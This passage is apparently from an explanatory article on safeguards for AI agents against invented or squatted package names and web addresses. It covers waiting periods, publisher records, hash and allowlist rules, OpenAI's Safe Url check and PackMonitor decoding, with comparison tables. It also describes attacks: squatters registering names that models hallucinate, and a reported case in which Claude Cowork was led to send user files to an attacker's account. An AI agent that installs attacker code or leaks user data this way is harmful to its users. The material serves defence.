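A waiting period probably works less well against squatted names. When an attacker takes over a popular package, many people install the bad version and somebody soon notices. A package under an invented name may get only a few installs a week. Socket reports that critics also object that an attacker can wait for the period to end. Eriksen's harmless react-codeshift was three months old when an audit described it as a recognized package, so it would have passed any of the usual waiting periods.

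Default settings may not block even a newly squatted name. JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours* reports that pnpm 11 waits by default until a release is one day old before installing it, while npm doesn't wait unless the user sets a period. But pnpm's default allows a younger release when no older one fits the request. A newly registered name has no older releases, so pnpm would apparently install a package that a squatter published the same day. Recent versions of pnpm enforce the wait strictly if the user sets it explicitly.

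Waiting also delays security fixes, so the update service Dependabot exempts them, and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait when a project's current version has a known flaw. The age of a release isn't always clear. For one kind of software on GitHub, Dependabot uses the date of the underlying code, so 100-day-old code released yesterday passes a seven-day wait. Skills that agents download directly from GitHub could have the same problem.

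### Who published it?

On npm and PyPI, a release can carry a signed record of the repository and automated process that produced it. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, which favoured packages with frequent releases, 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages had such a record for at least one release. For falcon, the record could confirm that the package came from falconry/falcon, but not that the agent chose the right project, because a different package could have an equally good record for its own repository.

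pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. An attacker with a stolen password can publish a release, but it may lack the usual record. The rule blocked installs of 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular packages and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones, mostly because a maintainer had published a fix for an older version by hand. Its protection is limited too. Only 17.5% of attacked packages had earlier evidence to compare with, and in the reconstructed attacks, the attackers could have added the missing evidence to 15 of the 17 releases that the rule flags.

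*Domain-Verified Skills (DVS) Protocol* (Zhou, 2026) proposes using a skill's web address to identify its publisher. A publisher declares the start of an address, such as `https://example.com/`, and an agent accepts a skill as that publisher's only if the skill's address begins with it. On GitHub, the declared part must include the owner, because everyone's code shares the github.com domain. The agent must also get the user's consent before running a skill's scripts.

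This would stop a copy under another owner's handle from passing as the original. It wouldn't help an agent that had the wrong publisher in mind, and anyone who took over a lapsed domain or an old handle would inherit its identity. Zhou's draft expired in September 2026 and is not an adopted standard.

Another draft, led by the internet company Cloudflare, adds hashes. A website publishes a list of its skills with the hash of each, and an agent should refuse a skill that doesn't match its hash, according to specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery*. This catches a damaged or altered file. But the list and the skills normally come from the same website, so an attacker who controls the website can change both. An agent that kept the hash from its first visit could at least detect the change.

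### Limits on what an agent can open

A network allowlist is a list of websites that an agent's programs may contact. It stops an agent from reaching an invented domain, even if somebody has registered it. It doesn't distinguish between packages on the same site, so a list that includes pypi.org allows every package there.

Approved sites can also pass data to strangers. Willison reports that Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own developer service, and that PromptArmor showed a user's files could be sent to an attacker's account there. The default list of approved sites for Google's Antigravity included one that lets anyone record incoming requests. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and that a very strict list produces so many warnings that people stop reading them.

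Some tools restrict exact addresses instead of whole sites. Claude's web-fetching tool opens only addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned, so the model can't use it to open an address it made up. Links on fetched pages have weakened this kind of rule in the past.

Before an agent opens a web address, OpenAI checks whether a separate web crawler with no access to conversations has already seen that exact address. If it hasn't, the agent has to find another source or the user sees a warning. OpenAI designed this check to stop private data from leaking inside an address. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls the method Safe Url and explains that the user may see the information the agent would send and have to confirm it.

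These rules help with invented addresses, but an address that passes them can still be the wrong one. An agent could open the website readme.md instead of a local file if the crawler has seen that site, and a search can return a look-alike site. OpenAI says its check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy. The rules also don't control what a chat app fetches for previews, which have their own setting.

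### Stopping the model from writing an invented name

Developers can also prevent the mistake while the model is writing. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies on PyPI's finite list of packages, which had 706,618 entries at the time of the tests.

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and gives every possible next token a score. After the model writes the command `pip install`, PackMonitor rules out any token that couldn't lead to a package name on its list by setting that token's score to minus infinity. The model can end the name only when it matches a listed package in full. For example, if a model started to write "google-protobuf", which isn't on the list, instead of the correct name, "protobuf", PackMonitor would block the name before the model could finish it.

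The researchers tested five small open models with 1,000 rounds of generated questions each. They compared PackMonitor with giving the model a selection of real package names and with asking it to check its own answer.

| Model | No safeguard | Given real names | Checks its own answer | PackMonitor | Extra time with PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 0% | 13% |
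| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 0% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 0% | 8% |

Retraining a model on correct examples also helped. On a different set of questions, it cut the share of DeepSeek-Coder's recommended packages that don't exist from 16.14% to 2.66%, but the model's score on a programming test fell sharply, from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor left that score unchanged, as expected, since it intervenes only in install commands.

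The zeros follow from the design, since a name outside the list can't appear after `pip install`. A model that can't finish an invented name has to write a real one instead, and the study didn't measure how often that package suited the task. The tests also covered only install commands in chat answers, not agents or files that list a project's packages. PackMonitor needs access to the model's scores, which users of most commercial models don't have.

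An attacker can also get a name onto the list by registering it. Any check that a name exists has this weakness, because it doesn't show who registered the name. Suppose a model keeps inventing the same package name. On Monday the check finds nothing, and the install fails safely. On Tuesday an attacker registers the name for free. On Wednesday the same check passes, and the tool installs the attacker's code.

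*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* found that people still rarely register invented names, but attackers would have more reason to do so if tools relied on checking whether a name exists. Asking a second model to review the name doesn't solve the problem either, because similar models may share the same mistake, as *Names Can Hurt* warns.

An older copy of the list would give some protection because it would leave out names that attackers registered later. Liu and colleagues recommend updating the list regularly to include new packages. A reasonable compromise would be to update it but add only packages that are at least a few weeks old.

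### Which safeguards stop which faults?

| Safeguard | Wrong namespace | Wrong name in the right namespace | Unclaimed name | Name that changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petname | Yes, once saved | Yes, once saved | Yes, once saved | No, unless the identifier is permanent |
| Typed address or package URL | Yes, if the type is right | No | No | No |
| Owner-scoped name | No | Only if the owner is right | Yes, if the owner exists | No |
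| Lockfile with hashes | Only after a correct first install | Only after a correct first install | Only after a correct first install | Yes, for recorded files |
| Fixed registry order | Yes, for names in the private registry | No | No | No |
| Waiting period | No | No | For a few days | Often, if somebody finds the malware in time |
| Publisher evidence | No | Only if the right publisher is known | Sometimes | Sometimes |
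| Allowlist or fetch rule | Sometimes | Sometimes, for websites | Mostly, for websites | No |
| PackMonitor | No | No | Until somebody registers it | No |

Lockfiles and a fixed registry order take little enough effort for almost any project to use. A strict waiting period covers some of what they miss, but it delays updates. Protection is weakest in the second column, because the wrong name there may belong to a real project with a long history and an honest publisher. The agent then needs evidence of what the user meant, either from the project's files or from the user.

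| Safeguard | Speed | Coverage | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolver and policy program | An extra lookup for each new package | Only actions that can't bypass it | Rules and exceptions |
| Petnames | Saves time after the first use | Only names that somebody has saved | Correcting entries when projects move |
| Typed and owner-scoped names | Almost no delay | PyPI has no owner scopes | Correcting old references |
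| Lockfile with hashes | Almost no delay | Only packages already in the file | Updating it for security fixes |
| Fixed registry order | Almost no delay | uv by default, but not pip | Settings for each project, or a shared server |
| Waiting period | Days for each new release | Most JavaScript and Python installers, but not Go's | Exceptions for urgent fixes |
| Publisher evidence | Some blocked installs | About 40% of sampled npm and PyPI packages | Exceptions for releases published by hand |
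| Allowlist or fetch rule | Some warnings and blocked pages | Only programs that follow the rule | Checking who controls each approved domain |
| PackMonitor | 7 to 28% slower answers | `pip install` in chat, on models whose scores are accessible | Updating the package list |
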